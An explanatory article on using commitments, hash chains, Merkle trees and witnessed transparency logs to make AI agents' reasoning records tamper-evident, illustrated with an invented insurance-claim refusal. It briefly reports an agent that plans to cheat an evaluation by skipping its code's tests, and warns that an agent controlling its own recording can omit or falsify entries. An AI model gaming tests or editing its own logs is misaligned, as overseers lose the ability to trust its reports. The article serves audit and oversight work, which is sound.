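# Append-only transparency logs and hash-chain commitments for AI reasoning records

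## What it means to commit to an agent's reasoning

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send a letter. Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and the operator can store that text, along with the surrounding tool calls and results, as a reasoning record. A cryptographic commitment is a short value, computed from the record and given to outsiders immediately, that binds the operator to the record's contents. Anyone who later receives the text can check it against the value, which reveals nothing useful about the text before then. An append-only log collects these values and is designed so that outsiders can detect whether its keeper has changed or removed an old entry.

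Committing to an agent's reasoning is useful because written reasoning is often the best available evidence of why the agent did something, and the company that holds that evidence usually has a stake in its contents.

### A refused claim

Take a made-up case. A home insurer runs an agent that settles claims for water damage. On 3 March the agent receives a claim for a ruined kitchen floor, with photographs and a plumber's report, and writes six steps:

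1. The policy covers sudden leaks and excludes slow ones.
2. The claimant reports that a pipe joint burst on 27 February.
3. The photographs show dark staining around the joint, which suggests a slow leak.
4. The plumber's report puts the damage down to a sudden failure.
5. The report is short and has no signature, so the photographs count for more.
6. The leak was slow. Refuse the claim.

The agent then calls a tool that sends the refusal. Three months later the policyholder challenges the decision and asks what the agent made of the plumber's report. (Real records run longer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that its models may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.)

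The insurer is the operator. The recorder is the software that captures the agent's reasoning and actions and turns them into log entries, and the insurer runs it too. The log receives commitments, and we assume for now that an outside body keeps it. The policyholder is the affected person. An auditor, who might be an ombudsman, a regulator or a court's expert, has to judge in June what the agent wrote in March. There is also a provider, the company that supplies the language model, because this insurer rents one over the internet.

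Several people could want a different record by June. Step 5 looks bad to an ombudsman, so a claims manager might prefer a version in which the agent asks the plumber for a signed copy and gets no reply. An engineer might want to hide a bug, and an intruder might want to hide traces of a break-in. The agent could also change the record if it has write access to the files. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft data format at the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that writes the internet's technical standards), warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore has a separate field for the tool that made the record. Even an honest insurer can't show that it changed nothing, because its untouched file looks exactly like a carefully edited one.

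The policyholder can't fill the gap herself. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that developers and deployers may hold chains of thought that nobody else can get. These records can matter a great deal. In one case they cite, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

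A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the default in the format that Birkholz and colleagues propose, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Texts with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible texts than values, but nobody knows a practical way to find two of them. Trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond all the computers in the world. So if the auditor has the hash from March and computes the hash of the text that the insurer hands over in June, a match means the same text down to the last comma. (This cuts both ways. If the insurer moves its files to a new system that changes the line breaks, an honest record will fail the check, so the recorder has to keep the exact bytes.)

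Digital signatures are used to show who vouched for data. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given text, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signer then can't easily deny having signed without claiming that the key was stolen. The first goal that Birkholz and colleagues set for their format is to assure that a recording matches the conversation that actually occurred. But they concede in their security notes that a valid signature doesn't guarantee truthful contents, and that nobody can detect a change made before signing.

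A commitment works in two stages. The insurer takes the record *m* and a salt *r*, say 32 bytes of secret random data, and computes

*C* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. It gives *C* to someone else and keeps *m* and *r*. Later it hands over the opening, which is *m* and *r* together, and the checker computes the hash again and compares.

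The commitment is binding if the insurer can't find a different record, with any salt, that gives the same *C*. This holds because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. The commitment is hiding if an outsider can't learn anything useful about *m* from *C*. A hash without a salt is binding but may not be hiding. If an entry can only read "refuse the claim" or "pay the claim", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. The salt prevents this guessing.

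### Why the owner's own log is not enough

Suppose the insurer keeps its records as rows in a database. In June an administrator can rewrite step 5 in the row for 3 March. A column of hashes next to the text would not reveal the edit, because the administrator can replace the hash too.

Signatures stop an intruder who lacks the key, but they don't stop the insurer, which has it. The insurer can write the new step 5, date it 3 March, sign it and delete the old version. The auditor then finds a valid signature on a false record and has nothing to compare it with. Birkholz and colleagues note that the signer sets the timestamps inside the record, and that someone who can manipulate them can backdate it. The February version of their draft also recommends write-once storage for archives, which makes tampering harder for a rogue employee. But an auditor who doesn't trust the insurer must still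 rely on the insurer's claim that it was using this storage in March.

It helps if the insurer gives *C* to an outsider. If it did so on 3 March, the new step 5 won't match *C*, and because the commitment is binding, the insurer can't find a salt that makes it match. The mathematics is almost the same as for the hash in the database column, but now someone outside the insurer holds the value. For a single claim, emailing *C* to the policyholder would be enough. An insurer with thousands of claims a day needs a log for all the commitments, and outsiders need a way to check that the log's history hasn't been rewritten, which hash chains and Merkle trees provide. The insurer can still alter its own file, but it can't pass the altered file off as the original.

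### Which text the commitment fixes

A commitment fixes a string of bytes, and with current models the choice of string matters a lot. The raw chain of thought is the text the model itself generated before reaching its answer. An operator can get it from an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how a server should return the raw text from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. Customers of the hosted models can request a summary, or carry the reasoning from one call to the next in an encrypted block.

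The same goes for Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary that customers can get instead, and many versions of Claude return no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did return its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*. If an insurer upgraded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Claude 4 model, its log would show no visible break, but entries after the upgrade would contain summaries instead of the full thinking.

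A commitment to a summary covers only the summary's text, not the reasoning it describes. For example, the summary for 3 March might read: "Compared the photographs with the plumber's report and concluded that the leak was slow." That is a fair account of the six steps, but it would be equally fair if the agent had discounted the report because of the neighbourhood the plumber works in, which is the sort of thing the policyholder most needs to know. The commitment holds the insurer to that sentence but doesn't show which version of the reasoning it summarises. It also preserves any mistake the summarising model made.

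Encrypted reasoning has a different weakness. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) examined the blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic send to customers and concluded that they appear to be authenticated ciphertext, which customers can't read and which the provider's servers reject if altered. Anthropic names the field "signature", but Green found what appears to be no digital signature in it. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says the field is used, when a customer sends a block back, to verify that Claude generated it. The provider runs this check, and an ombudsman with a public key can't do the same.

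The insurer can still commit to the encrypted block, and in June the auditor can confirm that it is the one from March. But she needs the provider to decrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues note that where providers encrypt the reasoning, the ability to audit depends on their cooperation. She also has to trust the provider's report of the decrypted text. With some common encryption methods, including those Green thinks are likely here, a party that chooses the keys can construct a block that decrypts to different texts under two different keys. The provider would have to plan this before sending the block, which is unlikely when only a kitchen floor is at stake, but the possibility makes a hash of encrypted text weaker than a hash of the text itself.

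### Reasons to keep the reasoning private

Publishing every record immediately would make quiet rewriting much harder without any need for hiding, but it would also expose the policyholder's address, her finances and the state of her kitchen. Birkholz and colleagues warn that reasoning can contain inferences about a user's health or political opinions, and that tool calls can pick up passwords and keys. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials in 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning that developers had put online without knowing what they contained. That is only about one item in every 570 blocks, and not all of them came from real users, but the genuine sessions alone held 33 passwords and 62 API keys, the codes programs use to log in to a service.

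Security and trade secrets are also reasons not to publish the reasoning. If step 3 were public, dishonest claimants would learn to clean up the staining before they take their photographs. Competitors could work out the insurer's rules for settling claims, and the names of the agent's tools would help an intruder map the insurer's systems.

The provider worries that a competitor could train a cheaper model on a better model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. OpenAI gives this as one reason its servers remove earlier reasoning when, for instance, a customer switches to a different model family or organisation mid-conversation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. These are the company's own accounts of its motives, and secrecy also benefits it commercially.

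The insurer's reasons for confidentiality are good ones, but they are also convenient for a company with something to hide. A policyholder who is told that the reasoning is confidential can complain that she can't see the text, and that the insurer may have replaced it with a better one by the time anyone does. Committing in March addresses only the second complaint. The insurer publishes *C*, keeps the text private, and in June shows it only to the ombudsman, who can confirm that it is the March text. Everyone else sees only 64 meaningless characters. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar division without cryptography, in which incident reports carry redacted logs and investigators can ask for more complete ones. A commitment would let those investigators check that the complete logs hadn't changed while they waited.

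But *C* can't make the insurer open anything. If the insurer refuses, or says it has lost the salt, a law, a contract or a court has to compel it. The text may also be gone for ordinary reasons. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, in which case the provider's copy would be gone before June. Birkholz and colleagues give six months as the minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and recommend at least twelve. They also see commitments as a way to delete personal data on time and still allow verification later. That works only if somebody kept a copy, because nobody can recover the six steps from their hash.

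### What to ask about a record

By June the ombudsman has a text from the insurer and a value from the log. These cannot settle whether the text is "genuine" because that question is too vague. It combines at least five others, and the ombudsman can learn little about the rest from a good answer to one.

- Was the record altered after the insurer committed to it? Here the ombudsman only has to compute a hash.
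- When did the record exist? A date that the insurer typed in is no evidence, while a date from the log may be.
- Is anything missing? The insurer could leave out a step, or it could have run the agent four times on the same claim and logged only the run it liked.
- Was the record true when the recorder made it? If the recorder logged a text that the agent never wrote, the hash will match that text perfectly.
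- Does the record explain the refusal? The agent may really have written all six steps while something else produced the decision. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually led to an answer or action, and Ezell and colleagues, who want investigators to have these texts, acknowledge that the texts are not always faithful.

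## Hash chains and Merkle trees

So far the insurer has sent out one commitment for one finished record. A real recorder writes entries while the agent is working, across thousands of claims a day, and few outsiders want to store every value it produces. Hash chains and Merkle trees reduce any number of entries to a single 32-byte hash. An outsider who holds that hash can detect a later change to any entry.

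### Chaining the six steps

Suppose the recorder makes a separate salted commitment to each of the six steps about the kitchen floor, and call these entries *e*₁ to *e*₆. In a hash chain, every new link is the hash of the previous link and the new entry together:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value *h*₀, such as 32 zero bytes, because the first link has no predecessor. The recorder computes *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁), then *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂), and so on up to *h*₆, storing each link beside its entry. To check the chain, the ombudsman opens the six commitments, recomputes the links and compares them with the stored ones.

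Say the claims manager edits step 3 so that the photographs show "years of staining". Her new text has a new commitment, so the third link no longer matches. She can overwrite *h*₃ with the right value for the new text. But the recorder computed *h*₄ from the old *h*₃, so the fourth link fails, and if she corrects that one, the fifth fails. She has to recompute every link from the third to the end.

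The chain also fixes the order of the steps. Suppose the agent decided to refuse and only then found a reason to discount the plumber's report. The insurer might want to swap those two steps so that the reason seems to come first. Six separate hashes wouldn't reveal the swap, because each text would still match its own hash. In the chain, the fifth link would have to be the hash of *h*₄ and *e*₆, which doesn't match the stored *h*₅.

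Now suppose the manager deletes steps 5 and 6 along with their links. The ombudsman recomputes the four remaining links, and they all match. The record now ends with the plumber's report, without the step that looks bad, and nothing in the file shows that there were ever six steps. The manager could also write two new steps and chain them to *h*₄.

She could also change any of the records and recompute every link from *h*₁ onwards, which takes a laptop well under a millisecond. The ombudsman would then find no faults in the chain. A chain kept only on the insurer's own disk therefore reveals little more than careless edits.

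### Who needs to hold the last link

The ombudsman can detect both truncation and rebuilding if she received *h*₆ in March. A chain cut to four entries ends in *h*₄, and a rebuilt chain ends in a value other than *h*₆. She doesn't need *h*₁ to *h*₅, because changing any of them would change *h*₆.

To see why, suppose the insurer had two different sets of six entries that both lead to the same *h*₆. The last step in each case is a hash of 64 bytes with the same result. Either the 64 bytes were identical or the insurer has found a collision, meaning two inputs with one hash. If they were identical, the two chains agree on *e*₆ and on *h*₅, and the same argument applies to *h*₅, then to *h*₄, and so on back to the start. The sets differ somewhere, and at that point the insurer must have a collision, which nobody knows how to find. (Two sets of different lengths would need a link that happens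 to equal the 32 zero bytes of *h*₀. That is just as far out of reach.)

A signature on *h*₆ can't prevent a rebuild, since the insurer holds the key, but it can help prove one. If the ombudsman keeps a signed *h*₆ from March and gets a different one in June, she can show both to a court. The alternative to relying on her copy is to anchor the link, that is, to publish it where the insurer can't change it.

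Entries after the last anchored link have no protection. If the insurer sends out a link every midnight, the claims manager has until midnight to rewrite the day's reasoning. Sending a link after every step leaves her almost no time but requires one message per step.

### Linked time-stamps

Hash chaining goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposes a way to show when a document existed without trusting the service that stamps it. A client sends the service a hash of her document. The service returns a signed certificate with a serial number, the time, her identity, her hash and linking information. The linking information consists of the same details from the previous request and a hash of that request's own linking information. When the next request arrives, the service tells her who made it.

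Anyone who later doubts a client's certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which must contain the first client's hash. They can then keep checking certificates in either direction along the chain. The service can't insert a backdated document among the old certificates because it has already given them to other clients. This check depends on enough clients keeping their certificates, so a second version of the scheme links each request to several neighbours instead of one.

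Haber and Stornetta conceded that one fraud remained possible. The service could prepare a chain of fake certificates "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger", which is the rebuild attack again. The usual defense is to publish the chain's current hash. Surety, a company that has run a chain on these principles since 1995, has had its hash printed in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). A forger who rebuilt that chain would also have to replace every library's printed copies to avoid detection.

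The 1991 paper also explains why routine logging makes it harder for a company to falsify its records. A firm produces many documents a day and learns only later which few are incriminating. If it stamped them all at the time, it is then too late to change those few. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Most of the insurer's records fit this description, since on 3 March nobody knew that this policyholder would complain. But if a claim looks like trouble from the first day, the insurer has a reason to falsify the record before logging it.

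### Keys that change with every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses a different problem, that of a machine that can be trusted until an attacker breaks in. The machine rarely connects to anyone who could hold its hash-chain links. One example is an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank.

The machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted server. For each entry it extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a tag that nobody can produce without the key. Then it replaces the key with a hash of itself,

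*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ)

and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the insurer's recorder after step 4 finds the key for step 5. He can't run the hash backwards to get the earlier keys, so he can't make valid tags for altered versions of steps 1 to 4. The server can compute every key from *A*₀ and check all the tags.

This design also exposes truncation. When the log ends, the machine writes a closing entry and deletes the last key. An intruder who cuts the log short can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point because the key for that point no longer exists, so the server will detect that the ending is missing.

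After the break-in, the intruder can write whatever he wants, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect those entries. An insurer that secretly keeps a copy of *A*₀ is a bigger problem for the policyholder, because it can derive all the later keys and rebuild the log with valid tags. In a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey acknowledged more generally that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. Changing keys therefore protects the insurer against an intruder, but protecting the policyholder against the insurer still requires somebody else to hold a link.

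### Fixing the bytes

The argument that *h*₆ fixes everything before it relies on each entry being one definite string of bytes. Carelessly written software can violate this assumption even if the hash function is secure.

If a recorder writes a claim number and a payment with nothing between them, claim 1 with a payment of 2500 and claim 12 with a payment of 500 both become "12500" and have the same hash. The salted commitment H(*r* ‖ *m*) has the same weakness if the salt can be any length. An insurer that committed to the word "unsigned" could later count the first two letters as the end of the salt and open the commitment to "signed".

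The solution is to encode the fields so that a reader can divide the bytes in only one way. Salts can have a fixed length, and other fields can start with their length. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), usually called RFC 6962, is a specification for public logs of website certificates. It gives each entry a type number and limits the length of every field.

The same content can also have several encodings. Two programs can write the same tool call with its fields in a different order, so the hashes differ, as they do when line breaks change. To avoid this, everyone can convert the data to one agreed form before hashing it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) does this in its log for agents on personal computers, hashing a canonical form of each action's data. A checker in June then needs the conversion rule as well as the text and the salt.

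### Agents that work in parallel

The six steps came one after another, but an agent can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents that run at the same time. For example, one sub-agent might study the photographs while another reads the plumber's report, and the main agent waits to weigh their findings.

The recorder can still force all actions into one chain, as in Zhang's system, where a single component called the committer numbers them in sequence. The chain is easy to check, but its order may show only which entry reached the committer first. A reader could wrongly conclude that the sub-agent with the plumber's report already knew what the photographs showed.

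The other option is to let each sub-agent have its own chain, starting from the main agent's last link before the split. When the main agent resumes, its next entry takes in the last link of both branches:

*h*(joined) = H(*h*(photographs) ‖ *h*(report) ‖ *e*)

The chain has become a graph whose branches split and rejoin. If a path of hashes leads from one entry to another, the recorder must have had the first entry before it computed the second. Entries on separate branches have no relative order, which fairly reflects how the work was done.

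Branches also give the insurer a new way to leave something out. Suppose a third sub-agent concluded that the leak was sudden. If the joining entry omits the last link of that sub-agent's branch, the insurer can delete the whole branch and every remaining hash will still match. The entry at the split should therefore record how many sub-agents the main agent starts, so that a checker knows how many branches to expect.

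Schneier and Kelsey proposed something similar for separate machines. In their "hash lattice", each machine sends its latest chain value to others, which record it in their own logs. Anyone who rewrites one machine's history then has to rewrite the others too. This would help much more if the insurer exchanged values with its model provider or a rival insurer than if it exchanged them only among ten of its own servers.

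### From a chain to a tree

Checking one old entry in a long chain takes a lot of data. If the insurer puts all its claims into one chain and the ombudsman holds the latest link, she needs every entry from the disputed step to the end to recompute that link. In a chain of a million entries, this averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes.

In a paper that Stornetta (1992) wrote with Dave Bayer and Haber, the three turned to trees to reduce the storage and checking that time-stamps require. The trees are Merkle trees, after Ralph Merkle, who devised them in the late 1970s. Laurie and colleagues build theirs from two rules:

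leaf = H(00 ‖ entry)

inner node = H(01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

Here 00 and 01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The hash at the top is the root. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left side holds the largest power of two below the total and the right side holds the rest, so the number of entries determines the shape of the tree.

Without the two prefix bytes, one root could stand for two different lists. For example, a log with two entries and leaf hashes *a* and *b* would have the root H(*a* ‖ *b*), which is also the root of a log whose only entry is the 64 bytes *a* ‖ *b*. The insurer could claim either list without finding a hash collision.

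It could also use the trick to hide a document. It submits a meaningless 64-byte entry whose second half is the hash of a document that nobody else has seen. Later it claims that those 64 bytes were an inner node and "proves" that the document was an entry in the log. The 64 bytes would not have stood out in a log full of random-looking commitments. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with 00 and the input for an inner node with 01, so one can't be mistaken for the other. A Go software library documented on pkg.go.dev (2025) still defines both bytes for this reason.

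### A tree with seven entries

The six steps and the tool call that sent the refusal make seven entries. Seven divides into four and three, and the three into two and one. Writing N5–6, for example, for the node above entries 5 and 6, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
          N1–4                N5–7
         /    \              /    \
     N1–2      N3–4      N5–6      N7
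     /  \      /  \      /  \
   N1    N2  N3    N4  N5    N6
```

Suppose the ombudsman holds the root and wants to check step 5, in which the agent discounted the plumber's report. The insurer opens that commitment and sends an inclusion proof, which consists of N6, N7 and N1–4. She calculates:

1. N5 = H(00 ‖ *e*₅)
2. N5–6 = H(01 ‖ N5 ‖ N6)
3. N5–7 = H(01 ‖ N5–6 ‖ N7)
4. root = H(01 ‖ N1–4 ‖ N5–7)

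If the result equals the root she holds, step 5 was the fifth of seven entries. The proof is 96 bytes long, and she has not seen the text of any other step. If the insurer had changed step 5 after she got the root, it would need different values for N6, N7 or N1–4 that still lead to the same root, which would require a hash collision at some level of the tree.

A consistency proof shows that a later, longer log still contains the earlier one. Suppose the ombudsman received the root N1–4 when the log had only four entries. When the log has grown to seven, the insurer sends her the new root and one other hash, N5–7. She computes H(01 ‖ N1–4 ‖ N5–7) and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order, and all new entries come after them.

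If the claims manager had rewritten step 3 in between, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash. The insurer would then have to find a value for N5–7 that combines with the old N1–4 to give the new root, which would again require a collision. Deleting entries and restarting from an earlier point fails in the same way.

One hash is enough here because four is a power of two, so the old root is a node of the new tree. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes: N3, N4, N1–2 and N5–7. The ombudsman combines N1–2 and N3 to get the old root, then uses all four hashes to get the new one. Because N1–2 and N3 go into both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both trees.

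### How large the proofs are

An inclusion proof has at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. In a log of a million entries, a proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Laurie and colleagues give a limit one hash higher for consistency proofs. The table uses 32-byte hashes and entries.

| Entries in the log | Longest inclusion proof in a tree | Average data needed in a chain |
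|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | 160 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 16 megabytes |
| 80 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 16 gigabytes |

Zhang reports exactly 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions.

The tree in RFC 6962 is nearly the same as the history tree that Crosby and Wallach presented in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The paper assumes that the log's operator is completely untrustworthy, so outsiders should demand the two proofs described above, which it calls membership proofs and incremental proofs. The history tree works because a full subtree never changes again. The operator can therefore recreate any earlier root by ignoring later entries, and show how the new tree extends the old one.

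To test the design, they collected four million system messages from thirteen of their department's servers and logged them twenty times, for 80 million entries. A proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain using the same 20-byte hashes. Proofs that a later log extended an earlier one took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, depending on how far apart the two versions were.

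Their proofs are several times larger than the 864 bytes in the table, partly because every node also carried 20 bytes of searchable labels. On a single processor core, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second and spent 83% of that time on signatures. That load would be negligible for an insurer with a few thousand claims a day. The tree nearly doubled the storage needed, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of messages. Those were short system messages, so the overhead would be proportionally smaller for reasoning records that run to thousands of words.

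The labels let the ombudsman check the results of a search. Each node summarises the labels below it, for instance whether any entry there is a refusal. If she asks for all refusals, the insurer can skip whole branches, and she can verify from the summaries that they contain none. The same method lets a company delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to. In one test, Crosby and Wallach removed 98% of the entries and still had a tree that an auditor could check. But the search depends on accurate labels, so it will miss a refusal that the insurer logs as a payment.

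A Merkle tree is as easy to rebuild as a hash chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrator rights on the computer can stop the logging program, alter the stored data and construct a new tree. The tree's small proofs are useful because outsiders can check them often with little work. Crosby and Wallach insist that outsiders must do so, because a log keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root is free to tamper with everything under it.

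### The integrity claim

Suppose the ombudsman has a root *R* for a log of *n* entries, from a source she trusts and the insurer couldn't alter. The insurer gives her a text, a salt and an inclusion proof for position *i*. If the text and salt match the entry, and the proof leads to *R*, then the insurer committed to this text at position *i* before anyone could have computed *R*. If the insurer also gives her a later root with a valid consistency proof from *R*, then the later log contains all *n* entries in the same positions. Valid proofs for the same position in two consistent logs must yield the same entry, a property Crosby and Wallach call historical consistency.

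The claim depends on an unambiguous encoding and on a hash function that has no known collisions for as long as anyone might want to check the record. Haber and Stornetta noted that when a hash function breaks, all the old time-stamps made with it become doubtful. They cited MD4 as a practical choice, Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, and researchers have since found collisions for both. Haber and Stornetta's remedy, in their 1991 paper, is to put the old certificates into a new log that uses a stronger function before the old function fails.

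Under those conditions, the ombudsman can say that no committed entry in the insurer's log has changed relative to a root she already trusts.

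## Certificate Transparency as a model, and where reasoning records differ

The ombudsman still needs to get a root, and by June it is too late to ask the insurer for one. Certificate Transparency, the system of website-certificate logs specified in RFC 6962, has dealt with this problem since 2013. Its long record of failures shows how append-only logs behave in practice.

### The DigiNotar break-in

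A certificate is a short file that ties a website's name to a public key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site and then signs the file. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust, and each authority can sign a certificate for any website, so one careless or hacked authority puts every site at risk.

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. An attacker with a false certificate for a bank can pose as the bank to any customer whose traffic he can intercept. The bank may never find out, because he shows the certificate only to his victims. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this break-in motivated Certificate Transparency. Its logs give the bank a chance to see a false certificate, though they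 can't stop an authority from signing one.

### From application to receipt

Suppose the bank applies for a new certificate.

1. The authority makes a precertificate, which has the same contents as the future certificate plus a marker that stops browsers from accepting it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a receipt, a signed promise to publish the precertificate.
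4. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate and signs it.
5. Each log adds the precertificate to its Merkle tree within a set time and publishes a new signed tree head.
6. A customer's browser checks the receipts and refuses the connection if there are too few.
7. Monitors download the logs' entries, and the bank looks for certificates it never asked for.

The precertificate is needed because the receipts go inside the certificate, so the logs have to see the certificate's contents before it exists. *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* gives the marker's technical name, "poison extension".

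Logs in the original design return the receipt immediately, so nobody has to wait for a certificate. They then have a limited time, conventionally 24 hours, to add the entry. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses this deadline. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), a post for Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, reports several incidents in which important logs missed it.

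Authorities log their certificates because browsers refuse unlogged ones. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. The logs must have at least two different operators, and Chrome must still accept at least one of the logs when it checks the certificate. But a copy of Chrome that hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days stops checking receipts, because it would otherwise reject good certificates whose receipts come from logs too new for its list.

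Monitors check the log by rebuilding the tree from the downloaded entries and comparing the result with the signed root. They also check the authorities by searching the entries for particular website names. Google monitors the logs too. Chrome's requirements include 99% availability, consistent contents and valid proofs, and a team aims to respond to problems within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

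A receipt doesn't prove that the log has published the certificate. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* points out that the usual test, submitting certificates and checking whether they appear, works only if nobody is malicious. A dishonest operator could publish all the test certificates and withhold a single false one. Chrome used to require one receipt from a log that Google ran. It dropped this rule in April 2022, a year after it began auditing receipts to check whether logs had published the certificates they covered.

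### Split views

An insurer that runs its own log could commit a more sophisticated fraud by keeping two trees. It gives the policyholder's lawyer the root of a tree with the original step 5, and it gives the ombudsman the root of another tree, in which the agent asks the plumber for a signed copy. Both receive valid inclusion proofs and, as the log grows, valid consistency proofs, each for their own tree. This is a split view, and the proofs can't reveal it because they only relate an entry or a later root to a root the checker already holds.

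The insurer can never rejoin the two trees, because any later tree that extends the lawyer's version must contain the original step 5 and so can't extend the ombudsman's. The insurer has to keep the lawyer and the ombudsman on separate trees for as long as both continue to check.

If the lawyer and the ombudsman ever compare tree heads, they'll discover the fraud. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that two signed tree heads of the same size with different roots prove that someone altered the log. If the sizes differ, the lawyer and the ombudsman can ask the insurer for a consistency proof between the two heads, which it can't produce. The insurer might blame a technical fault, so two heads of the same size are better evidence. But the comparison may never happen, because the ombudsman may not know that the lawyer has a tree head.

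Witnesses compare tree heads on users' behalf. A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw. This check requires one old tree head and a short proof, so the witness doesn't have to store any entries. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the format of these signatures and suggests that users demand them from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

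The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses the insurer must corrupt to maintain two conflicting trees. Say there are *n* witnesses and every checker requires signatures from *k* of them. The insurer then needs *k* signatures for each tree. Any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members, and those members have signed both trees, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, the insurer would have to corrupt three of them. With a quorum of three, it needs to corrupt only one. With four witnesses and a quorum of two, it doesn't have to corrupt any, because it can show each tree to a different pair. But a high quorum makes the system more fragile. If four of five witnesses must sign, nobody can verify new entries while two are offline.

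The calculation assumes that all checkers choose from the same witnesses. If the lawyer and the ombudsman trust sets that have no witnesses in common, the insurer can show each set a different tree.

Witnesses also can't judge what is in a log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can make sure that everybody sees the same firmware in the log, but checking that the firmware is legitimate is a job for monitors who know that field. Because witnesses don't judge contents, one witness can serve almost any log. The OmniWitness network covered six, including logs for Android software and for modules in the Go programming language.

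A public blockchain can take the place of chosen witnesses. It is a hash chain that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so everyone who reads it should find the same values. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies this idea to Sigstore, a service that logs software signatures. The insurer would post its tree head on the chain, and the lawyer and the ombudsman would both read it there.

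Checkers then have to trust that nobody controls enough of the network to rewrite the chain. They also need an accurate view of the chain, which for most people means relying on a company that runs a copy. Even then, the insurer could post both roots and point the lawyer to one and the ombudsman to the other, and each would find a genuine entry. To prevent this, the insurer has to name a single account in advance, and checkers have to read everything that account posts. They also have to check that each root extends the previous one, unless a program on the blockchain does so.

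| What the checker relies on | Whom she has to trust | How a dishonest log could still deceive her |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt alone | The log | It never publishes the entry |
| Comparing tree heads | Other readers, to keep their tree heads and share them | It keeps its audiences apart |
| Witnesses | Enough witnesses that two quorums always share an honest one | It corrupts or secretly runs some of them |
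| A blockchain | The network, and her own connection to it | It posts two trees in different places |

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes blockchain anchoring for the records of AI agents but doesn't test it. Brömme accepts that time-stamping services or transparency logs could serve the same purpose if their trust assumptions are made explicit. The log's trust domain matters more than the choice of technology. Brömme warns that an append-only log within the operator's own trust domain may provide evidence of tampering but doesn't, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model. Moving the log to a subsidiary or a rented server doesn't remove the operator either.

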